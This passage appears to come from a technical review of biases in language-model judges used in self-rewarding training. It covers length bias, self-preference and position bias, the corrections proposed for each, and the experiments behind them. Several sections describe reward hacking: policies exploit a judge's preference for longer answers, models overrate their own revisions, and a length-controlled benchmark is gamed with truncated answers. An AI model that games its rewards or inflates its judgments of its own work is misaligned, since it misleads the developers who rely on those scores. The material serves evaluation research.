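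The PRIMEAPE comparison also partly answers the objection. The human annotators saw the same extra content as the judges but chose the longer answer less often. They may have missed some useful details, so the gap isn't an exact measure of error, but the argument about extra content should mostly apply to both groups. This suggests that length bias is real in most of these judges, and that people share a large part of the judges' preference for longer answers. A control that removes the whole preference will therefore also remove some useful content.

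### Comparing models at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the benchmark score. They left the GPT-4 judge as it was and estimated what its verdicts would have been if both models had written equally long answers. They fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

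The first two terms, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$, are the general strengths of the evaluated model and the baseline. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off at large values, very large differences in length have little more effect than moderately large ones. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ and the $\psi$ terms are each model's sensitivity to it.

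After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts to get the length-controlled win rate. If the other terms add up to −0.5 on some prompt and length contributes 0.6, the predicted chance of winning is 52% with the length term and 38% without it.

Controlling for length made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models (p = 0.07 for the difference). Several open models that had gone through preference training fell in the benchmark's ranking, which would make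 sense if they had benefited from the old score's length bias.

The corrected score can still be gamed. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut all but the strongest to a few characters. The regression attributed the resulting losses to the answers' shortness, so the win rate was 3.7% on the raw measure but 25.9% on the corrected one. Penalizing large values of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. The method also has to extrapolate when a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, because few prompts then have two answers of equal length.

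Correcting win rates for length doesn't change what a policy learns. A training loop can keep selecting the longest answers while its developers report a length-controlled win rate. The original self-rewarding experiment predates the correction, so its reported win rates don't include it.

### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

A simple way to control length during training is to change which answers form the preference pair. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the self-rewarding loop by also training the judge on its own assessments of its judgments. To control length, it treats answers with similar scores as equally good, then chooses the shortest of the good answers and rejects the longest of the bad ones.

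A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of the two bands (it has nothing to do with the ratio $\rho(y)$ in the DPO loss). If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, they are

$$\text{top band: } \big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big], \qquad \text{bottom band: } \big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\big]$$

Suppose the scores run from 3.0 to 4.6 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The top band is 3.96 to 4.6, and the bottom band is 3.0 to 3.64. In the top band, say the 4.6 answer has 2,400 characters and another answer, scored 4.0, has 1,500. In the bottom band, the 3.0 answer has 1,200 characters and another, scored 3.6, has 2,200. The original rule would pair the 4.6 answer with the 3.0 answer, so the chosen answer would be twice as long as the rejected one. The new rule pairs the 4.0 answer with the 3.6 answer, so the chosen answer is 700 characters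 shorter than the rejected one.

The rule also weakens the quality signal. In this example, the score difference within the pair drops from 1.6 to 0.4. In general, the rule guarantees a difference of only $(1-2\rho)$ times the full range, which is 0.32 here. At $\rho = 0.5$ the bands meet, and at higher values the rejected answer could score higher than the chosen one.

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used seven answers per prompt and eleven judgments per answer. Over four rounds, average answer length on AlpacaEval stayed close to 2,000 characters, going from 1,899 in the seed model to 2,003 at the end. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.92% to 39.44%. A self-rewarding baseline with the same length rule but no extra judge training reached 35.49% at 2,005 characters. This is good evidence that a model trained on its own judgments can improve its benchmark results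 without writing much longer answers, and it makes a pure length effect a less likely explanation for the original gains.

To test the rule itself, the researchers varied $\rho$ in the fourth round:

| Method | $\rho$ in round four | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 0 | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| Self-rewarding | 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
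| Self-rewarding | 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0 | not reported | not reported | 2,212 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 2,127 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.35 | not reported | not reported | 2,067 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.4 | 39.44% | 39.45% | 2,003 |

Stronger control gave shorter answers in both methods, but whether this was an improvement depends on which win rate is used. As $\rho$ went from 0.1 to 0.3 in the self-rewarding baseline, the raw rate fell by more than three points and the length-controlled rate rose by a third of a point, which is probably within the noise. GPT-4 liked the shorter answers less, and the regression attributes nearly all of the difference to length. Dropping answers above 2,500 characters instead lowered both rates relative to $\rho = 0.1$, to 33.33% raw and 32.90% length-controlled.

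The table also shows that length grew slowly without any control. Before round four, answers averaged 1,967 characters for the self-rewarding baseline and 2,064 for Meta-Rewarding, so one uncontrolled round added about 5% and 7%, respectively. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes the uncontrolled loop as a "length explosion", but its ablation turned the control off for only one round. Its seed model also wrote much longer answers than Yuan and colleagues' first model, which may have left less room for growth.

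With $\rho$ at 0.3, answers got shorter in the baseline and longer in Meta-Rewarding. The extra training may have made the judge more biased toward length. But the judge's scores also changed in other ways, so their spread within the bands may explain the difference instead. The model certainly preferred longer judgments when it acted as meta-judge, and the researchers had to drop training pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded a length threshold.

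*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar control to reinforcement learning with a self-judge. The model compares its own answers in pairs, and an answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. A win counts only if the winner's length is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the loser's, and it earns credit equal to the loser's length divided by the winner's. If a 1,100-word answer beats a 1,000-word answer, the win earns 0.91; if the shorter one wins, it earns 1.1. If the longer answer has 1,220 words instead, only a win for the shorter one counts, because the longer one exceeds the 1.2 limit. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges showed no excess preference for length when answers were within 25% of each other in length, which supports the basic idea.

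Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SERL and with several baseline methods, then compared the results on AlpacaEval. SERL raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.37% to 59.90%, with answers averaging 3,017 characters. Their version of self-rewarding, which omitted the human seed data, reached 51.29% at 3,074 characters, and Meta-Rewarding reached 54.73% at 3,081. Longer answers therefore can't explain SERL's lead over these two. In summarization, however, SERL produced longer answers than self-rewarding (1,190 against 922). SERL also differs from the baselines in several other ways, including how it trains the judge, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the length rule.

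### Changing the loss or the reward model

Park and colleagues kept the preference pairs and changed the DPO loss. They started by subtracting a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the policy should maximize. Carrying this through the usual DPO derivation gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens. When the chosen answer is longer, the added term is positive. The loss then starts out lower, as if length already explained part of the preference, and the policy has less left to learn from the pair.

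The update on each pair is proportional to a weight equal to one minus the value of $\sigma$. At the start of training $m$ is 0, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 200 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.12, and one whose chosen answer is 200 tokens shorter gets 0.88. Training still makes the chosen answer more probable in both cases, but the second pair produces a much larger update.

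Whether this removes a judge's bias depends on $\alpha$. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time when they are 200 tokens apart. The log-odds of its preference are 0.85, so an $\alpha$ of about 0.004 would cancel it. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 would overcorrect, and the policy would learn to prefer the shorter answer. If the judge's bias grows over the next rounds, the original value will become too small, so developers would have to measure the bias again after each round.

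Park and colleagues tested their loss on human labels with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Compared with ordinary DPO runs that produced answers of the same average length, it improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, as judged by GPT-4. During two passes through the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The regularized model improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long as ordinary DPO's. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO learns length first and then has trouble learning subtler features.

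Developers can also reduce length bias in the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs that share internal features. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and the developers then discard the first and use the second as the reward. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small second model to the relationship between length and reward, which need not be a straight line. They use this fit to remove the effect of length from the reward.

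Both methods need a reward model that developers can train. A prompted self-judge has no separate length output to discard, but developers could estimate how its scores vary with answer length and subtract that effect in each round. Removing all correlation between scores and length would make the judge worse if longer answers are somewhat better on average, because even a perfect judge's scores would then correlate with length.

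### Length penalties in reinforcement learning

Much of the recent work concerns reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns directly from scores rather than from preference pairs. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the usual remedies. Developers set a limit, such as 4,000 tokens, and subtract a fixed or growing penalty from the reward of any answer that exceeds it. Some apply the penalty only to correct answers, so that the policy doesn't learn to give shorter but less accurate answers.

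Answers that a judge scores against written criteria have no such clear line between right and wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model was trained with rubric-based rewards but no length penalty, and the length of its answers grew out of control without a matching gain in correctness. With the penalty, length stayed stable. With a plain version of the training algorithm, answers instead shrank almost to nothing.

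Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found that adding length to the reward can also teach the policy the wrong lesson about quality. In the training they study, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

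If four answers have quality scores of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66, their average is 0.63, so training makes the last two more probable. A bonus of 0.10 for being short raises the first answer's reward to 0.70 and the average to 0.655. Training now favors the first answer most, even though it is the worst. It also makes the third answer less probable, because 0.64 is now below the average, although neither that answer's quality nor its reward has changed.

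Such reversals are common when quality scores are close together. Weng and colleagues applied the length adjustment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* to stored groups of answers and found that 11.73% of advantages changed sign. When they converted the same scores to pass-or-fail rewards, only 0.30% did.

Their alternative calculates advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for that group, so no advantage can change sign. The bonus is larger when the answers in that group have similar quality scores and smaller when one is clearly better than the others.

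They tested this on Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, with a separate, frozen reward model as the judge. On Qwen3-4B, training for quality alone raised the average benchmark score from 20.46 to 32.04 and length from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. These counts include the model's reasoning before its answer. The new method scored 32.28 with only 2,845 tokens, while two methods that put length into the reward scored about 29.2 at a similar length. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the new method similarly kept 98.4% of the quality gain with outputs 32% shorter.

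All of the gain in the average score came from dialogue and creative writing, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers. On IFBench, which uses a program to check whether a model follows precise instructions, training for quality alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 53.00 to 40.11. Adding length control shortened the answers and kept the gains in dialogue and creative writing, but the IFBench score remained low, at 39.00.

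## The judge's preference for its own writing

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants. This is harder to measure than length bias, because a program can count an answer's words but can't directly measure its quality. If a strong model picks its own answer nine times in ten, it may be biased, or its answers may be better that often.

Let $s(y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the score that the answer deserves. The average of $s(y)-q(y)$ over the judge's own answers shows how much it overrates them. But a lenient judge overrates everyone's answers, so a proper measure also subtracts the same average for answers by other authors:

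$$\text{self-preference} = \mathbb{E}[\,s(y)-q(y) \mid y \text{ own}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,s(y)-q(y) \mid y \text{ by others}\,]$$

If a judge gives its own answers 8.5 on average when they deserve 7.5, it overrates them by 1.0. If it gives other models' answers 7.2 when they deserve 6.8, it overrates those by 0.4, and its self-preference is the difference, 0.6. Studies differ mainly in how they estimate $q$. Many use other language models in place of human raters, and these models have biases too.

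### Recognition and familiarity

A judge can favor its own text even if the prompt doesn't name the author. One explanation is that the judge recognizes its own writing and rates it higher for that reason.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models recognise and prefer their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised articles from two news collections. Each model was then shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and was asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. All three models recognised their own summaries more often than chance, and GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time. The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. The experiment had no human quality ratings, but if two models judged only quality and agreed about it, the confidence each placed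 in its own summary would add up to 1, and the actual sums were higher.

Panickssery and colleagues then used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Recognition rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. This also held when they trained a model on one news collection and tested it on the other. As a control, they trained models on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as length and number of vowels, and found the same linear relationship between recognition and preference.

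This supports a link between self-recognition and self-preference, but it doesn't establish which causes which, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices. Both measures are averages of confidence, so a general rise in confidence could move both further from one half and produce part of the correlation.

Experiments that change the label on a text provide more direct evidence. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the names attached to two summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the one labeled with their own name, though only on one of the two news collections. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in ten newer models. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and all ten models scored the selections on a seven-point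 scale. Judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 under the label "your own selection" and 4.50 under the label "another language model". They gave other models' selections 4.91 and 4.48, so the label changed the score by about the same amount whoever had made the selection.

Without labels, the preference disappeared on average. Chae and colleagues estimated it at 0.003 points after controlling for the quality of each model's selections and how strictly each judge scored. (This excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores; including them raises the estimate to 0.18.) A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the selections contained none of the model's own wording, which suggests that wording may trigger the bias. Individual judges varied a lot, so the average may hide real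 preferences for and against their own selections.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer an explanation based on wording. They argue that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and lower values mean more predictable text. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text, so a preference for low perplexity would look like a preference for its own answers.

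Wataoka and colleagues took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users had voted for the better one, and grouped the pairs by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models they tested as judges favored predictable answers more strongly than the users did. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs by two other models. For a given difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose the first answer about equally often in both groups, so authorship seemed to have little additional effect.

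Familiarity probably doesn't fully explain self-preference. One judge, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable text more than people did but underrated its own answers. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their study, because they couldn't access its perplexities.

### When every candidate is the model's own

In the self-rewarding loop, the policy writes all the candidate answers to a prompt, so the judge can't favor its own answer over another model's. If it adds the same bonus to every answer it recognises as its own, all the candidates get that bonus and their ranking doesn't change. A model could therefore strongly favor its own answers over other models' in benchmarks without this affecting its training data.

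Familiarity works differently because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's quality plus $\lambda f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the average log-probability per token (the negative logarithm of the perplexity) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference. For two answers A and B,

$$s(A)-s(B) = q(A)-q(B) + \lambda\,[f(A)-f(B)]$$

If answers A and B are equally good and have perplexities of 1.5 and 2.0, then $f$ is about −0.4 for A and −0.7 for B. With $\lambda$ at 1, A scores 0.3 higher only because the model was more likely to write it. Over thousands of prompts, the chosen answers would be the ones with the model's most common openings, structure and phrasing, and other ways of writing would become rarer. Recognition could have a similar effect if the judge gives a larger bonus to text that looks more like its own. However, Panickssery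 and colleagues found that recognition was weaker when a model saw only one summary at a time, and Yuan and colleagues' judge also scores answers one at a time.

A preference for familiar text could also grow even if $\lambda$ stays fixed. DPO makes A more probable relative to B, which tends to widen the gap between $f(A)$ and $f(B)$. The next judge shares the updated weights, so it gives A a larger undeserved margin. This resembles the self-judge whose log-odds multiply in each round, because part of the score is again the model's own log-probability.

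All of this depends on whether a prompted judge gives higher scores to more familiar answers when a single model wrote them all. Wataoka and colleagues compared answers by different models, whose perplexities probably differ more than those of four samples from the same policy. The effect within a loop could therefore be much smaller than their results suggest.

### How much remains after controlling for quality

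Much of the self-preference researchers have measured comes from imperfect estimates of quality. Wataoka and colleagues treated human votes as the correct verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but 42.5% of the votes against them, and they report the difference, 0.52, as its bias.

A perfect judge could get a similar figure if some of the votes were wrong. Suppose GPT-4's answers are better in 90% of pairs, and voters choose the worse answer 10% of the time, whichever model wrote it. Mistaken and correct votes against GPT-4 would then each make up 9% of all votes. A perfect judge would agree with only half of the votes against GPT-4 and with nearly 99% of the votes for it, so its measured bias would be 0.49. The real error rate among Chatbot Arena voters is uncertain, but a large gap alone isn't enough to demonstrate self-preference.

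Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge unable to solve a question may also be unable to tell which answer is right. If it then guesses, it will often choose its own wrong answer, and earlier studies would count this as self-preference.

To control for this, they collected cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They then replaced it with another model's answer to the same question, also worse than the reference, and had the judge compare again. If the question is just hard for the judge, it should favor both inferior answers about equally often, so they count only the difference as self-preference. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% of being better than the reference, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. The self-preference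 is therefore about 20 points, though this comes from just 20 questions.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant. On the summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, the effect reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a probability of about 48%, but gave other models' inferior summaries nearly 70%. These figures come from only 59 summaries in one collection and 104 in the other, and GPT-5 rather than human raters decided which summaries were inferior. Roytburg and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning experiment, so the link between recognition and preference may still hold.

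The remaining 10.4% is an average over very different models. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no self-preference after the correction. Self-preference was 4.9 points for the model with 7 billion parameters, 9.2 for the one with 14 billion and 11.9 for the one with 32 billion. Asking judges to reason before deciding didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and some Qwen models became more biased.

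The correction may also remove too much for a self-judging loop. If another model's answer is as predictable to the judge as its own, both get the same familiarity bonus, and the subtraction cancels it. The method tests whether the judge favors its own answers over other models' answers, but a loop is more affected by whether the judge favors its own typical answers over its unusual ones.

Some models underrate their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 prompts. They treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. When a pair of equal answers included the judge's own, they asked the judge to choose between them in both orders and counted how often it picked its own answer both times. They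 then subtracted the rate at which it picked a designated answer in equal pairs by other models.

Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Averaged over all 20 models, the difference from baseline was less than two percentage points.

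Yang and colleagues say the baseline removes general preferences for style and length, but it doesn't. It counts every pair twice, with each answer as the designated one once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but a judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still appear to favor itself, and one that likes a style it seldom uses will appear to disfavor itself. The quality matching is also approximate, since the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the limit for calling two answers equal.

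*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures models' preference for their own answers by comparing how different models rank the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The measure is the average rank an answer gets from the seven other models, minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality can't explain the difference.

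All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The average places in this table follow from the study's mean ranks and win rates:

| Model | Place given by other judges | Place given by itself | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
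| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

The differences aren't fully comparable between models. Claude Opus 5 has a smaller difference than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it ranks its own answers first almost every time. The other judges already place those answers second on average, so it could hardly gain more than one place.

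Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt made little difference. The average bias without them was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. This small effect is hard to reconcile with the large effect of labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment, though the prompts there used the phrase "your own selection" and didn't name a model. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

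Scores and rankings also gave different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A judge may give low scores to everything, which wouldn't affect how it chooses among its own answers in a loop, because that choice depends only on the differences between their scores.

Ansari and colleagues used other models as the standard and hadn't completed their review by physicians. Their measure therefore shows that each model disagrees with the other judges in its own favor, but not that the other judges are right. A model presumably writes by the same standards it uses to judge, so it will tend to rank its own answers highly even without recognizing them. If it favors detailed answers when judging, it will also write them. Yang and colleagues' measure also includes this effect,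 while Roytburg and colleagues remove the part that comes from standards the judge shares with other models.

These studies suggest that most of the raw effect in earlier work came from differences in quality and uncertain verdicts. The remaining effect is small on average but substantial in some strong models. The studies do not settle how a judge ranks several answers by the same model, which is the comparison a self-judging loop makes.

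### Repeated refinement without training

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model's ratings of its own work change when it revises the same text repeatedly. The researchers asked six models to translate, write sentences from a list of required concepts and solve mathematics problems. After each attempt, the model listed its errors, revised the text and scored the new version. It kept the revision only if this score was higher than the previous one.

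The models increasingly overrated their own work over ten rounds of refinement. One graduate student checked 50 examples of Yoruba-to-English translation from before and after refinement. Both the student and the models deducted points for errors on a scale from 0 down to −25. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement, but the models' own scores rose. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.06 points and its final ones by 14.6. The gap grew from 9.62 to 17.6 points for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, which was already near the 25-point limit.

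In one example, the source sentence says that the team now has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 wrote "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" and gave itself a perfect score of 0, while the human rater still gave it −11.

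These results measure how much a model overrates its own work, without subtracting how much it would overrate work by others. GPT-3.5, for example, might miss most errors in any translation from Yoruba, not just its own. To provide further evidence of self-preference, the same judge would need to score another model's revisions.

Part of the increase would occur even with an unbiased judge. If eleven versions of a text are equally good and the judge's scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be too high by 1.59 on average. Refinement selects for these errors when it keeps a new version only if it scores higher. The model's weights and judging prompt stay the same throughout, so in this experiment a fixed judge becomes less accurate on the texts its own scores have selected. Xu and colleagues call this amplification of self-bias, but it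 doesn't show that the judge itself has become more biased.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies the same problem in essay writing. One model writes essays, evaluates them under a different prompt, and revises them in response to its own feedback. Human annotators score the essays by the same criteria, and the paper defines reward hacking as a significant divergence between their scores and the model's. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the feedback changes the text in the model's context window but not its weights.

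To test whether self-preference grows across training rounds, successive versions of the judge would need to score the same set of answers, as in the test for length bias. The answers would be matched for quality but differ in how typical they are of the model. None of the self-preference studies described here follows a judge through successive rounds of training. The closest is Panickssery and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, which shows that training can change how strongly a model prefers its own text, but that experiment directly trained the model to recognize its own text.

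### How a verbal habit spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a stylistic habit spread through rewards and reuse of model output. The company's models began to use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%.

The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for this personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without either word. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

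But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only to samples with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a particular verbal habit. The habit then becomes more common in the model's output. Developers use some of this output for supervised training, which makes the model still more likely to repeat the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

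In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

This is good evidence that a small stylistic preference in a reward can spread to other contexts and survive into a later model. It doesn't demonstrate self-preference, because OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model calculated the reward or whether the preference for creature words grew stronger. A constant reward, followed by retraining on the model's output, could explain the spread. If a judge that favored familiar text had also scored the answers, it might have added to the growth, since "goblin" would have been more familiar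 to each new version.

The habit was also unusually easy to find. Users complained about the model's overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher had noticed the creature words and asked the team to count them. A slowly growing preference for one way of opening an answer or organising an argument would be harder to notice, partly because developers are used to reading the model's most typical answers.

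### Disguising the author

If judges favor text because they recognize its style, changing that style before they see it should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Five models answered the questions and gave reasons, then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. The study focused mainly on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. In these cases, choosing its own answer correlated with identifying it as its own ($r = 0.63$).

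An outside model then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges less likely to recognise their own answers and more likely to choose the other model's correct ones. In four additional models, accuracy on these cases rose by about three to seven percentage points. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 26.78% to 33.52%, so it still chose its own wrong answer about two times in three.

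The change didn't seem to work by making the answers worse. Human annotators who compared 500 answers with their altered versions found no difference in quality, and the same edits had much less effect when a judge saw them in other models' answers. When Mahbub and Feng included cases in which the judge's own answer was correct, the edits raised accuracy for six of nine models but lowered it by 2.80 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.06 for Llama 4 Maverick. Some of the original bias may have been a measurement problem. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three of the models on the same set of questions, only Llama 4 Scout still showed self-preference, at 6.5 points.

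Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in its own style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but the judges became better at identifying their own answers and chose their own wrong ones more often. With no difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief" and conclude that changing the wording can't remove it, since a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct.

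They also gave each judge its own answer with the other model's reasoning, and the other model's answer with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the other model's correct answer when their own reasoning accompanied it, so style can sometimes outweigh agreement with the judge's own answer. The weaker models tended to favor the other model's reasoning, even when it supported their own wrong answer.

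Mahbub and Feng tested verdicts but didn't train a policy on them. In a self-judging loop, changing two words in every candidate wouldn't hide anything useful, because the judge doesn't need to tell its own answers from a rival's. Developers could instead have an outside model rewrite all four candidates in one neutral style, let the judge score the rewritten versions, and train on the originals. This should reduce the advantage of typical phrasing, but it would also hide real differences in clarity and tone. The judge would still favor conclusions it agrees with, which are usually the ones the policy reaches most often.

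Developers could also change how the judge decides. Yang and colleagues ask it to compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority verdict. They report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Another option is to estimate how a self-judge's scores vary with perplexity and subtract the effect, as developers can for length. This too would discard some useful information, since correct answers tend to have higher log-probabilities.

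## Position bias and score inflation in a judge that is also trained

A policy can learn to write longer answers, but it can't learn to come first in the judge's prompt, because position depends on how the comparison is set up. If developers randomize the order of the two answers, a judge that favors the first one makes mistakes unrelated to the content of either answer.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 40% of pairs and is right on the rest. If the answers are in random order, half of the positional verdicts are right by luck, so 20% of the labels are wrong. As with Wilson and colleagues' random label flips, the expected update is 40% smaller but points in the same direction. In general, a share $p$ of purely positional verdicts multiplies the expected update by $1-p$. Position bias therefore makes training less efficient, while a length bias of similar strength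 changes what the policy learns.

This holds only if the order is random. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several judges with a few human labels, was tested on data where the judges saw the answers in the same fixed order nearly every time. Methods that ignored the order got worse, while the version that estimated a separate position effect for each judge stayed stable. A developer who always listed the newest model's answer first would have the same problem.

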